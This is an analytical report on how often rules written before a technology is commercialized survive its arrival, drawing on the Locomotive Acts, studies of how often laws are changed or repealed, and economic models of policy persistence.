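# Do rules written before a technology commercializes survive its arrival?

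## What counts as a pre-commercial rule and as survival

Governments usually regulate a technology after people have started using it, but sometimes they write the rules while it is still in laboratories or in the hands of a few enthusiasts. They have done this for genetic engineering, drones and parts of the early internet, and several governments are now doing it for the most capable AI systems. Once firms start selling the technology, the rules apply to an industry that did not exist when officials drafted them. Some rules stay as they were. Legislators loosen others, courts cancel a few, and sometimes products change until a rule no longer covers them. This report examines how often each of these happens and why.

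### The dilemma of control

Most discussion of the subject starts from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge. He argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge called the process in between entrenchment. Investment, jobs, users and habits grow up around a technology, and other technologies come to depend on it, so restricting it disturbs all of them.

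People who write a rule before the industry arrives choose the early side of the dilemma, acting while it is easy to act and accepting that they are guessing. Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to most technology regulation, thinks the dilemma implicitly advises this approach of controlling new technologies while they are young and manageable.

Collingridge himself advised making decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and undo it at small expense, and he called the expense of applying the remedy the "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the choice turns out wrong. He also wanted societies to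 keep several technical options open, prefer many small units to a few huge ones, move in small steps, and keep scrutinising technologies that had already become entrenched. His examples of the opposite approach included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which required long lead times, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure.

Survival measures how far an early rule constrains what happens later, which matters to anyone who hopes to rely on one, but it doesn't show whether the rule was good. A bad rule can last for decades. If the people who wrote a rule loosen it after five years because evidence shows the danger is smaller than they feared, Collingridge would have counted that as the system working as it should.

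The dilemma is also a tendency, with plenty of exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the strongest versions of the dilemma are wrong. One reason is that a new technology often causes harm in familiar ways. A new factory process still emits known pollutants, which regulators understand before they understand the process. Collingridge also thought that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes might come from similar past decisions, even when people know little about the new technology. Comparing old cases is a way to look for that knowledge.

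### Arrival, survival and the other fates

A rule is pre-commercial if a government adopts it as a law, regulation or binding guideline before firms sell the technology or people use it at scale. Commercial arrival is when firms begin selling the technology to the public in volume. This rarely happens on a single day, so each case needs a stated marker, such as a regulator's first product approval or the first mass service.

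A rule survives if it is still in force, officials still apply it, and it still requires roughly what it first required. It weakens if it remains in force but requires less, covers fewer cases or carries smaller penalties. Other outcomes are possible.

| Fate | What happens | Does the rule survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | Officials go on applying it, with small edits at most | Yes |
| Tightened | Lawmakers add demands, cases or penalties | Yes |
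| Relaxed by its authors | The body that wrote the rule cuts its demands | It weakens |
| Opened by exemptions | The text stands, but officials permit named firms or classes of users to do what it forbids | It weakens as the permissions add up |
| Pre-empted | A higher level of government cancels the rule or bars rules of its kind | No |
| Struck down | A court voids it | No |
| Unenforced | The text stands and officials stop applying it | No |
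| Obsolete | The rule stays in force, but people use products that it does not reach | On paper only |
| Replaced | A new law takes over the subject | As far as the new law repeats the old demands |
| Postponed | Lawmakers push back the date on which it starts to bind | Too early to tell |

The rows overlap. For example, a legislature can relax its own rule by writing an exemption into it. Pre-emption in this legal sense is unrelated to "pre-emptive" regulation, which means regulating in advance.

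A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, whereas a law without one stays in force if nobody acts. Each renewal is therefore a small piece of evidence that somebody still wanted the rule, or at least that nobody minded it enough to object.

Whether a rule restricts or favours an industry also matters. Most early rules restrict it, but some favour it, most commonly through a liability shield or safe harbour, which stops people from suing firms over certain acts. When firms arrive, restrictions gain opponents with money, while shields gain defenders among the people and firms that profit from them. Putting both kinds into one survival rate would make restrictions look more likely to survive than they are.

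Whether a rule came "before" a technology commercialized is a matter of degree. Cities wrote the taxi laws that ride-hailing companies ran into for an older trade, without imagining ride-hailing. New York wrote its licence for Bitcoin businesses with the technology in mind, after trading had begun but before the mass market developed. Neither rule fits the definition cleanly, and a strict reading would exclude many of the interesting cases.

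### The Locomotive Acts

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, the "Red Flag Act", is probably the best-known example of a law that stifled a new machine, and it shows how much depends on these definitions.

The machine was the traction engine, a heavy steam engine that moved itself along the road, mostly between farms. An Act of 1861 had limited such engines to ten miles an hour in the country and five in towns, and had let the Home Secretary restrict them wherever local authorities complained. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons in April 1865 that he had never banned the engines from any district. But in several places he had confined them to the night, generally from ten or eleven in the evening until six or seven in the morning. Farmers hated these hours, and Hansard records Lord Kinnaird, who owned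 two engines and had farms five miles apart, warning the Lords that he would have to give the engines up if such hours applied to him.

The 1865 bill was meant as the remedy. It would take away the Home Secretary's power and, in exchange, limit engines to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each engine would need a crew of three, one of whom would walk ahead to warn people with horses. The bill was presented to Parliament as relief for the farmers who used the engines, though people now remember the law as an assault on the invention. Its critics in the Lords thought it too lenient, and Lord Carnarvon attacked it for removing safeguards.

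Parliament was guessing at the details. The Commons voted 90 to 32 that the walker should keep *at most* sixty yards ahead of the engine, but the Act as passed required *at least* sixty and added the red flag. One member suspected that an engine going ten miles an hour would obstruct London traffic less than one going two. Grey also secured a clause preserving everyone's right to sue for injuries caused by an engine, the opposite of a liability shield.

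The Act was not a pre-commercial rule for traction engines. One member told the Commons in the same debate that engines had run through the streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years and passed his own door day after day. The Act preceded motor cars by about three decades, but nobody voting on it had them in mind. It covered them because it applied to locomotives propelled by steam "or other mechanical power". Lord Harris told the Lords in 1896, according to Hansard, that the courts had stretched this to any vehicle not moved by a horse or a man's legs, even a motorised tricycle. In October 1895 magistrates at Farnham fined John Henry Knight, who had built a small petrol car, and the man driving it, for using a locomotive without a licence. But enforcement was patchy. Another enthusiast, Evelyn Ellis, drove an imported car around England that year trying to provoke a prosecution, and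 the authorities did not prosecute him.

The flag requirement was the first of the Act's provisions to go. According to Hansard, an MP called it a useless precaution in 1877 and said the law often forced engine owners to break it. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag for England and cut the walker's distance to twenty yards, but kept the walker and the speed limits. The 1878 statute also tightened the rules by letting county authorities close roads to engines for up to eight hours a day and charge a licence fee of up to £10 a year. Some counties exceeded their powers and wrote by-laws that brought the flag back.

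In 1896, Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the old Acts. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, as reproduced by the legal database vLex, limits them to fourteen miles an hour. The old limits continued to apply to heavy engines. *The Law of Locomotives*, a 1916 guide for employers from Commercial Motor, still lists the 1865 Act's limits of four miles an hour on the highway and two in towns, 38 years after the flag requirement ended.

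The 1865 Act seems to have stayed in force through temporary renewals. Hansard's index links it to debates in 1897, 1902 and 1912 on Expiring Laws Continuance Bills, which Parliament used to extend laws that were about to lapse, and to a 1922 clause on Acts "to be continued temporarily".

The statute's flag requirement lasted thirteen years in England. Its speed limits lasted at least half a century for the machines that Parliament had in mind, but ended for cars in the year the British car industry started. Survival is therefore better judged separately for each requirement and each technology than for a whole Act.

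The Act of 1896 is arguably a better example of an early rule than its famous predecessor. Cars were already running in France and America, but Britain had hardly any, and Lord Harris admitted that the government was legislating "somewhat in the dark". The weight limit was two tons in the original bill, four when the bill reached the Commons and three in the final Act. The Commons debate, recorded in Hansard, was partly about how easy the rule should be to change. Anthony Mundella, a former minister, wanted to keep speeds out of the statute so that regulators could adapt them as the invention developed. Henry Hobhouse wanted speed in the statute and a small-scale trial first. Parliament set a ceiling of fourteen miles an hour in the Act and left much of the rest to regulations, and in 1903 it had to pass another Act to raise the ceiling to twenty. The Road Traffic Act of 1930 repealed both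 Acts. If the founding of the Daimler Motor Company in 1896 marks the industry's arrival, the fourteen-mile limit began in the same year and lasted seven years before Parliament relaxed it.

That marker has a weakness, because an effective restriction can delay a technology's arrival and so postpone the test of whether the restriction survives it. Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of the bill, told the Commons that England was greatly behind other countries and that foreigners held the chief patents. He blamed the existing law for keeping the vehicles out of Britain. He was arguing for repeal, so he had reason to overstate the law's effect, and the debates do not show how much of the lag it caused. But if he was even partly right, the old Act had helped to set the date of the industry's arrival.

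### Famous failures and missing cases

Chaplin also told the Commons that the law still required a red flag, and Lord Harris had told the Lords much the same, although Parliament had dropped the flag for England eighteen years earlier. The mistake has persisted. A photo caption in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (Marsden, 2015), a newspaper column for the Act's 150th anniversary, describes the car maker Charles Rolls in an imported French car behind a man with a red flag, "as the law of the time required". Most accounts now leave out the night curfews, the farmers who wanted the Act, and the speed limit that was still in force in 1916.

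Collecting early rules from memory favors notorious ones like the red flag laws, because a rule that works quietly gives nobody a reason to write about it. Collingridge's evidence had a similar bias. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he drew mainly on the hard cases of his day, which were nuclear power, the big sources of air and water pollution, and the history of the automobile. Several of these, according to the article, went better than people expected. The United States has had one large-scale failure of a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no projected radiation deaths, and fatal accidents in civil aviation have fallen for decades.

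Those successes are only indirect evidence about early rules, because in much of this history control came late. The article gives the example of cars, millions of which were on the road before anyone began to reduce their pollution. It also identifies areas where risk has stayed difficult to manage, including dangers that work by newly discovered mechanisms, dangers that depend on how people respond to an invention, and technologies with broad, loosely defined capabilities.

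Rules for technologies that never arrived are the hardest to count. Such a rule may last for decades because no industry exists to lobby against it, so counting it as a survivor would overstate how often rules survive. But leaving such rules out would also distort the record. Steam coaches carried passengers on British roads in the 1830s but had vanished by 1860. Knight, the motorist fined at Farnham, later blamed heavy tolls and hostile Acts of Parliament, and the coach owners and railway companies behind them. If he was right, those tolls and Acts were among the most effective restrictions on any road vehicle, yet a list based on today's industries would omit them.

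Differences in age also distort the record. The full history of the Act of 1865 is known, while a rule from 2015 has had only eleven years in which to fail, so the fact that it is still in force is much weaker evidence that it will last.

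## How often laws of every kind are changed or repealed

To compare laws of different ages, researchers use the hazard rate, the chance that a law in force at the start of a year will be changed or repealed during that year. The rate for laws in general can serve as a base rate for judging early rules. If a government loosens a drone rule after eight years, that is evidence about early rules only if governments loosen ordinary rules less often.

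A law's hazard is its chance of ending in a given year, and it applies each year to the laws that remain. If 1,000 laws each have a yearly hazard of 1%, about ten end in the first year and slightly fewer than ten of the remaining 990 end in the second. With a yearly hazard of *h*, the share left after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A 1% hazard leaves 82% of laws after 20 years, so about 18% have ended. A 4.5% hazard leaves 63% after ten years, so about 37% have ended.

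| Yearly hazard | Gone or changed after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 4.5% | 21% | 37% | 60% |
| 9% | 38% | 61% | 85% |

The rates of 1% and 4.5% come from research on US federal programmes. The 9% row doubles the higher rate, as the arrival of an industry might. The table assumes that the rate is the same every year, but for real laws it varies.

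### Federal programmes

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, in *After Enactment* (2010), followed the 2,059 federal programmes that the United States created between 1971 and 2003. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of being restructured or ended, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The chance of being ended was about 1%, so restructuring was about three or four times as common. Howell was arguing against the common academic view that laws are more or less permanent once they pass.

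About 15% of the programmes ended within 20 years. If 1% of the surviving programmes had ended each year, 18% would have ended by then, so the rate must have fallen. At 1% a year, about 10% would have ended in the first decade, so only about 6% of the rest can have ended in the second, or about 0.6% a year.

Berry and Howell argue that older programmes are safer because they have had time to gain interest groups and officials who protect them. But the average hazard can also fall without any programme becoming safer, because the weak ones go first. Suppose that a fifth of programmes face a 5% hazard every year and the rest face none. The average starts at 1% and falls to about 0.4% after 20 years, because most of the vulnerable programmes have gone. If age itself protects a law, keeping an early rule alive for ten years greatly improves its chances. If the average falls only because weak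 laws go first, an old rule that has never faced an industry may be as fragile as it was on its first day.

Elections also affected whether programmes survived. Terminations rose in the first year of the Reagan administration, when the Republicans had just taken the Senate, and cuts rose again after the Republican victories of the 1990s. Berry and Howell estimated that when the former majority parties lose 10% of their seats in Congress, spending on programmes falls by about 4%. A programme is at greater risk when the new Congress is further in ideology from the one that created it.

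### Landmark laws

The risk of repeal follows a slightly different curve for major laws. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa studied landmark US laws from 1951 to 2006. According to Good Authority, a political science site, he counted a law as repealed if it lost at least one major provision, so his "repeals" include much of what counts here as weakening. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), Ragusa reported that this risk rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then falls steadily for the rest of the law's life.

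The rise probably reflects the time opponents need to win power, since the people who passed a law seldom want to repeal it the next year. This fits later work by Ragusa and Birkhead, who reported in a London School of Economics summary, LSE (2015), that repeal becomes more likely when a united party takes control after a long time in the minority. For 1995, when Republicans won both chambers after decades in opposition, their model predicted that a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity would raise the probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it.

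Successful repeals are rare. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. They contrast this with the more than fifty votes Congress held between 2013 and 2016 on repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which remained in force.

Laws are easier to amend than to repeal. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined why later Congresses leave some significant laws alone and soon rewrite others. They found that laws passed by diverse coalitions are less durable than those passed by strong, unified coalitions, which can write the law they want and protect it. Court decisions and later political conditions also affect how likely a law is to be amended.

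Broad support may not make a law last, because a compromise can win enough votes to pass while leaving few people attached to its details. In a report on their follow-up project, reproduced in the grant database Grantome, the researchers found that laws passed under divided government, where different parties hold the presidency and Congress, are amended sooner. They also found that activist courts take advantage of vague wording to change what a law does. Their grant proposal had noted that firms have less reason to spend money on complying with a law they expect to change.

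### Agency rules

Most rules for new technologies come from agencies, so research on agency rules is the most relevant here. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) traced what happened to every rule in four complete sets of US regulations from the mid-1970s. The sets covered toxic air pollution and chemical testing at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), workplace safety at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and broadcasting at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The study calls each original rule a "parent" and counts every later final rule that modified, added to or retracted part of it.

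| Set of rules | Parent rules | Revised at least once | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPA, air pollution | 81 | 67 | 83% |
| EPA, chemical testing | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| OSHA, workplace safety | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| FCC, broadcasting | 41 | 23 | 56% |
| All | 183 | 133 | 73% |

The agencies published 462 revisions, about two and a half for every parent rule. The true rate is probably higher, since nearly half of the OSHA and FCC parent rules were themselves revisions of older rules.

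The 73% measures change of any kind, and much of the change was trivial. In one revision OSHA replaced an "of" with an "or" in the heading of a table. But a small correction could also alter what the law required. When OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in a rule on concrete construction, it turned a recommendation into an obligation. The EPA exempted a whole group of businesses from a permit programme through a revision it had not opened to public comment. The researchers did not sort revisions by whether they tightened or loosened a rule, so their figures don't show how often rules were weakened. But they do show postponements. At OSHA 22% of revisions were administrative stays, which suspend a requirement, and another 10% were extensions.

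The agencies usually said they had revised a rule on their own initiative. The next most common explanations were informal requests and formal petitions from interest groups. Wagner and colleagues relied on these explanations, but they suspect that many changes the agencies called their own idea began with a complaint or a threat to sue. Nearly three-quarters of the revisions to the chemical-testing rules recorded agreements that the EPA had negotiated with manufacturers. Only a third of all revisions went through formal notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft and the public responds. The EPA revised one testing rule, for a group of fluorine compounds, five times in six years without that procedure. Each revision looked small, but the researchers judged the combined effect to be significant.

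Every president since Jimmy Carter had ordered agencies to review their old rules, but more than 99% of the revisions were unrelated to those formal reviews. OSHA's revisions also did not jump in the two years after a new administration took office, unlike the pattern in Congress. The courts prompted few revisions, but these included some of the larger ones.

### Close referendums

These studies follow only laws that passed, so they leave open whether passing them made a lasting difference. A popular policy might still be in force after 40 years because people would have adopted it eventually. To test this, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. He compared measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed, counting those within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold.

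The method, a regression discontinuity design, works because narrow winners and narrow losers are nearly alike. A proposal that wins 50.4% of the vote and one that wins 49.6% have about the same public support and, on average, similar opponents and political surroundings. Small accidents of turnout or campaigning decide which ones pass. So if narrow winners are much more likely than narrow losers to be in force decades later, passing is the likely cause.

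Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, many of which had passed at a later attempt. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) used the same method on land conservation votes and found that towns where a measure barely fails go on to hold about 0.5 more referendums.

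The 80% figure corresponds to losing about 0.2% of policies a year, roughly a quarter of the rate at which federal programmes ended in their first 20 years. Part of the gap arises because Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in place if some version of it was in force, so a state could weaken a measure without removing it from the total. He also found that congressional bills that fail often pass later in a weaker form, which suggests that his method suits yes-or-no questions better than rules with a number that legislators can raise or lower.

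He thinks policies persist because people lose interest. A policy reaches the ballot when attention to it is unusually high, attention then returns to normal, and few people bother to reopen the question. He found no sign that policies build up their own support, which counts against the economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris's theory that a policy creates its own defenders. It also fits poorly with the view that interest groups protect older federal programmes, though a programme that pays people may be a special case. Policies that affected more people directly, or that had more press coverage before the election season, were less likely to last. That is a bad sign for early rules, because few people care about a restriction on something that nobody sells, and many more may care once they want to buy it.

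### Courts and other countries

Court precedents last much longer than programmes. *The Hazards of Precedent* applied the same kind of survival analysis to about 50,000 opinions of the Illinois Supreme Court from 1819 to 2005. Of these, 721 had ceased to be good law, and courts had overturned 413. A precedent's chance of being overruled is about 1% over its whole life, whereas the 1% for federal programmes was for a single year. Many opinions probably survive because no later case challenges them, much as a rule can survive because the technology it covers never arrives. The study also found that precedents of every age were at greater risk during certain periods of the court's history. The arrival of an industry could similarly raise the risk for the rules that apply to it.

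Evidence from outside the United States is thin, and comparable European rates are hard to find. Enrico Borghetto and Lars Mäder (2014), who cite *After Enactment*, study how European Union laws are revised. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark for software that answers legal questions, compares 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law as it stood on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of them, the court had cited at least one section that the legislature later amended or repealed. One in six Administrative Court judgments cited an act that no longer exists, such as the Civil Service Act of 1992. These figures count decisions, so amending one often-cited section can make thousands of judgments out of date. They do not give the chance that a law changes in a given year, but they suggest that heavily used law changes a good deal in a legal system very different from that of the United States.

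### Applying the base rates to early rules

No study appears to have measured how long rules last when governments write them before the industry exists. The figures for laws in general are substitutes, and the most precise ones come from spending programmes, which have grateful recipients from the start. A restriction on a future industry has no such recipients and is likely to face a growing number of opponents, so the 4.5% figure for programmes may well be too low for it. Agency rules are more similar in kind, but the 73% figure for them counts spelling corrections along with real retreats and covers rules of many different ages.

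The studies also define change differently. The Locomotives Act of 1865, for example, lost its flag requirement in 1878 but kept its speed limits. Wagner and colleagues' method would count that as a revision. Ragusa would call it a repeal if the flag requirement was a major provision, and Freitas-Groff would probably record the policy as still in place. A hazard rate for laws therefore means little unless we know which event it counts. For early rules, the most useful figure is the 4 to 5% for restructuring or ending, because it includes changes short of abolition. However, it also includes changes that made a programme stronger.

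At that rate, about 40% of rules written in 2015 would have changed substantially or ended by 2026 even if the arrival of firms made no difference. Finding that an industry got one rule relaxed within ten years is therefore weak evidence that arrival was the cause, especially since landmark laws are most likely to be changed or repealed around the ten-year mark anyway. A small sample of rules doesn't help much. Among a dozen ten-year-old rules, we would expect four or five changes at the base rate and about seven if the hazard doubled. But seven or more would occur by chance about one time in nine even at the base rate, and that calculation assumes a random sample, whereas examples of failed regulation are rarely collected at random. The timing and paper trail of each change can be better evidence than the count, for example whether a rule had stood untouched until firms began to sell and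 who then asked for the amendment.

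## Why the arrival of firms and users changes a rule's chances

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, point out that firms' lobbying for rules that help them and against rules that hurt them doesn't explain why adopting a rule early should matter. If farmers are organised well enough to keep a subsidy, they should also be able to win a new one, so the subsidy would exist today whatever an earlier government had done. For an early rule to have a lasting effect, adopting it must change something that later shapes the politics. Coate and Morris suggest that it changes what people invest.

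### A model of sunk investment

Their model has one firm, two periods and two sectors, A and B, which could be two regions or two kinds of product. The firm chooses a sector in each period, and each move costs it a fixed amount. A government policy, such as a subsidy, makes B more profitable, but costs citizens more than the firm gains from it. In the first period, the policy is simply in force or not. In the second, a politician decides whether to adopt it, and the firm can offer him a payment to do so. He cares about the country's total wealth and his own income, and he will give up γ units of national wealth to gain one unit for himself.

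Suppose the firm earns 10 per period in A. In B it earns 14 with the policy and 6 without it. Moving costs 3, the policy costs citizens 10, and γ is 0.8. The model is easiest to solve starting with the second period.

| In the second period | Firm starts in A | Firm starts in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm's profit with the policy | 11 (moves to B) | 14 (stays) |
| Firm's profit without it | 10 (stays) | 7 (moves to A) |
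| Most the firm would pay for the policy | 1 | 7 |
| National wealth lost through the policy | 9 | 3 |
| Payment the politician needs | 9 ÷ 0.8 = 11.25 | 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 |
| Result | No policy | Policy |

The same politician, facing the same firm, adopts the policy only if the firm is already in B. The firm would pay 6 more for the policy when it is in B than when it is in A, which is twice the moving cost of 3. In A, it must spend 3 to move before it can benefit, while in B it has already spent that money and would have to spend another 3 if the policy ended.

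In the first period, the firm chooses its location by comparing its earnings over both periods. If the policy is in force, a firm in A moves to B, because it would earn 20 by staying and 14 − 3 + 14 − 3.75 = 21.25 by moving and paying to keep the policy. If the policy is not in force, a firm already in B leaves, because it would earn 6 + 14 − 3.75 = 16.25 by staying and paying for the policy in the second period, and 10 − 3 + 10 = 17 by leaving. So wherever the firm starts, the policy exists in the second period only if it existed in the first.

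If moving were free, the past would make no difference, so policies should persist more where people have sunk more money in response to them. The result also depends on how corrupt the politician is, and with these numbers it holds only when γ is between 0.6 and 1. Below 0.6, his price is so high that a firm in A would not move even with the policy in force. Above 1, his price is so low that a firm already in B would put up with a bad first period, expecting to buy the policy in the second. A start-up that accepts losses under a hostile rule because it expects to get the rule changed is in roughly the same position.

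Coate and Morris also assume that only the firm lobbies, because the cost to each citizen is too small to be worth organising over. If citizens did organise, they could outbid the firm and the policy would fail. With several firms, each may leave the lobbying to the others, and the policy may then not persist. Evidence from close referendums suggests that the mechanism is not general. It is more plausible in new industries, where firms invest heavily based on what the law allows.

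### Favourable rules and restrictions

In the model, when a rule favours an industry, firms build businesses that would be much less valuable without it, and the more they invest, the more they will spend to defend it. One such rule is the liability shield in Section 230, the 1996 US provision that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

Coate and Morris briefly mention "anti new technology" policies, which can be in force at the start because nobody has invented the technology yet. In the example, let A be the old technology, B the new one, and the policy permission to use B. As long as the government withholds permission, the firm stays in A, where permission is worth only 1 to it. So a restriction that actually keeps firms out of B can be stable for the same reason a subsidy can.

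The danger to a restriction comes from firms that have sunk money into the technology anyway, by developing it abroad, selling it for an exempt use or ignoring the law. Permission is worth 7 to a firm already in B, and a start-up with no older business to return to would have even more at stake. A restriction therefore gains opponents as the industry grows.

Temporary permission can have the same effect, because one period of it is enough to move the firm to B, after which the firm will pay to keep the permission. Coate and Morris apply this reasoning to lenders such as the World Bank, which require governments to change a policy in return for a loan, and conclude that a temporary condition may change the policy permanently. An exemption or trial scheme that officials intend to be short may likewise end a restriction permanently if it gives firms time to invest.

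### Few firms or many

In *The Dynamics of a Policy Outcome*, Stanford economists Foarta, Callander and Sugaya (2022) study how firms respond to a rule after it passes, including by lobbying officials over its enforcement. Their example is a law that opens a monopoly to competition. New firms pay to enter the market. The former monopolist can then offer to buy one rival each period, but must spend money on lobbying to get each takeover approved.

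Whether the law works depends on how many firms enter. In the simplest version of the model, each firm's profit is proportional to 1/(*n* + 1)², where *n* is the number of firms. If a monopolist would earn 36 a year, each of two firms would earn 16, each of three 9 and each of four 5.76. With two firms, buying the rival raises the buyer's profit by 20 a year. The rival will sell for the 16 a year it gives up, so the buyer gains 4 a year, less the cost of lobbying.

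With three firms, the first purchase costs the buyer 9 a year but raises its profit by only 7, because the remaining rival shares the benefit of reduced competition. The buyer loses 2 a year on that purchase but gains 4 a year on the next, so a patient firm will buy both rivals if lobbying is cheap. With four firms, the first purchase loses about 2.5 a year, and the whole series loses money. The threshold in this version is therefore at most three firms. If more enter, competition lasts, and if fewer do, the market returns to monopoly. Expensive lobbying lowers the threshold. The threshold can be higher if larger firms have an advantage, as they do in many industries.

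A law that is going to fail can look better at first than one that will succeed, because firms enter in the hope that the monopolist will buy them at a high price. In a model by Foarta and colleagues, a politician who cares only about re-election would pass the law in either case, since voters see prices fall before the takeovers start. They compare the model with the deregulation of US airlines, where nearly all the new carriers disappeared, and of US trucking, where entry was cheaper and the number of regulated interstate firms tripled from 18,045 in 1980 to 54,629 in 1993. Two industries are too few to confirm a threshold, and Foarta and colleagues present the model as a simplification. But it describes how a rule can fail without anyone changing its text, in which case compliance in the first years is a poor guide to whether the rule will last.

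Foarta and colleagues don't model restrictions on a new technology, but the same arithmetic probably applies. Weakening a restriction benefits every firm in the industry, including those that did not pay for the lobbying. A company with most of the market receives most of the benefit, so it has more reason to pay. A thousand small sellers may dislike a rule just as much but lobby less against it.

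### The period before an industry organises

Both models begin with firms that are ready to lobby. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), by the legal scholar Matthew Wansley, examines the short period before that, when many different rules are politically possible. The firms may be start-ups without lobbyists, or they may have lobbyists but no trade association to make every firm contribute. Even a trade association needs time to get to know the relevant officials. Meanwhile, the industry hires people and the public gets used to the product.

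According to Wansley, US agencies usually miss this period because the law requires them to know too much before they act. An agency generally has to go through notice and comment, which firms can slow down by submitting large numbers of comments that it must answer. For important rules, it must also show that the benefits justify the costs, and it may then have to defend its reasoning in court. Nobody has good evidence on the costs and benefits of a product that has barely gone on sale, so agencies wait, and by the time the evidence arrives the industry may be strong enough to stop them. Administrative law therefore worsens Collingridge's dilemma of control.

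Wansley's main example is fracking, which extracts gas and oil by breaking rock with pressurised liquid. In 1998 an independent producer in Texas, George Mitchell, found a combination of techniques that made it work in shale. Small companies copied him and large ones followed. According to figures Wansley cites from the campaign group Common Cause, oil and gas firms involved in fracking spent $29.1 million on lobbying in 2001 and $110.2 million in 2010. By then several local economies depended on fracking.

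E-cigarette users arrived as quickly as firms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to block an imported shipment in 2009 by classifying e-cigarettes as an unapproved drug and device, but lost in court the next year. It proposed a new rule in April 2014. Between 2011 and 2014, the share of US high school students who had used e-cigarettes in the past month rose from 1.5% to 13.4%.

Opinions can also divide along cultural lines as people learn about a technology. Wansley describes an experiment in which people who knew almost nothing about nanotechnology did not divide this way over its risks. Among people who first read two paragraphs about its risks and benefits, 86% of those with hierarchical and individualist values thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 23% of those with egalitarian and communitarian values.

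Wansley concedes that the general claim rests on examples. Because regulation had already lagged in those examples, they show that the opportunity to regulate can close, but not how often it does. An industry that can block a new rule also can't necessarily remove an existing one, because removal takes a decision by a legislature, an agency or a court, while blocking only requires that nothing happen. That difference is probably the best argument for writing rules early.

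As a remedy, Wansley proposes letting agencies impose a temporary moratorium on a technology while they run randomised experiments. An agency would have to show only that the technology plausibly creates a significant risk, meaning that the feared harm is consistent with existing science. For fracking, an agency could have held a lottery among proposed drilling sites, allowed work at the winning sites and compared their groundwater with that at the losing sites. The moratorium outside the experiment would protect the comparison and stop the industry from becoming too powerful in the meantime. Courts could review the moratorium's start, length and scope, but not the experiment's design. Afterwards the agency would have to write an ordinary rule or lift the moratorium. Wansley recognises that the lottery's winners might themselves grow large enough to become too powerful, but hopes that including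 many sites would prevent this.

This would need a new statute, which Wansley did not expect Congress to pass. The second-best option under existing law is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Agencies issued 15% of major rules this way between 2003 and 2010. But they need "good cause" to skip the usual procedure, and courts interpret that narrowly. An agency would struggle to persuade a judge that the prospect of stronger industry lobbying is good cause.

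### Forces that protect a restriction

Companies that sell the older product often gain from a restriction on the new one, and they already have lobbyists. But they have less reason to support the restriction if they can buy their way into the new industry. The big tobacco companies could have pushed for a ban on e-cigarettes when start-ups were selling them. Wansley reports that they came to see e-cigarettes as a way to gain customers, and launched their own brands or bought the start-ups.

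Firms in the new industry can also have reason to defend a restriction. A second model, in *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021), has two competing firms and a politician who can set a minimum technical standard that only the leading firm can meet. The standard shuts out the weaker firm, and the leader shares the extra profit with the politician. But a leader that gets too far ahead no longer needs the protection and pays less for it, so the politician drops the standard to let the rival catch up. Foreseeing this, the leader stops improving its technology just before that point. The standard stays in place, with one protected firm and little innovation. Safety rules have other purposes, but one that is expensive to meet could attract the same kind of support.

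Firms that have already paid to comply with a rule also have a reason to defend it. If a company has built a testing laboratory to satisfy the rule, repeal won't return the money and will let competitors enter without spending it. Here, the sunk investment that Coate and Morris describe favours keeping a restriction. Costs that recur every year, such as inspection fees, give firms a reason to support repeal, which would end them. A rule with a high entry cost and low running costs should therefore keep more industry support than one with a low entry cost and high running costs.

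Accidents can quickly turn the public against a technology. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so one vivid accident may affect opinion more than years of safe use. Wansley was particularly worried about self-driving cars, because a crash caused by the least careful company could set back every company. Wansley cites earlier cases, including the Three Mile Island accident and the death of Jesse Gelsinger, a participant in an early gene therapy trial. An accident in an industry's first years could keep in place a restriction that firms were about to get relaxed, at least until attention fades.

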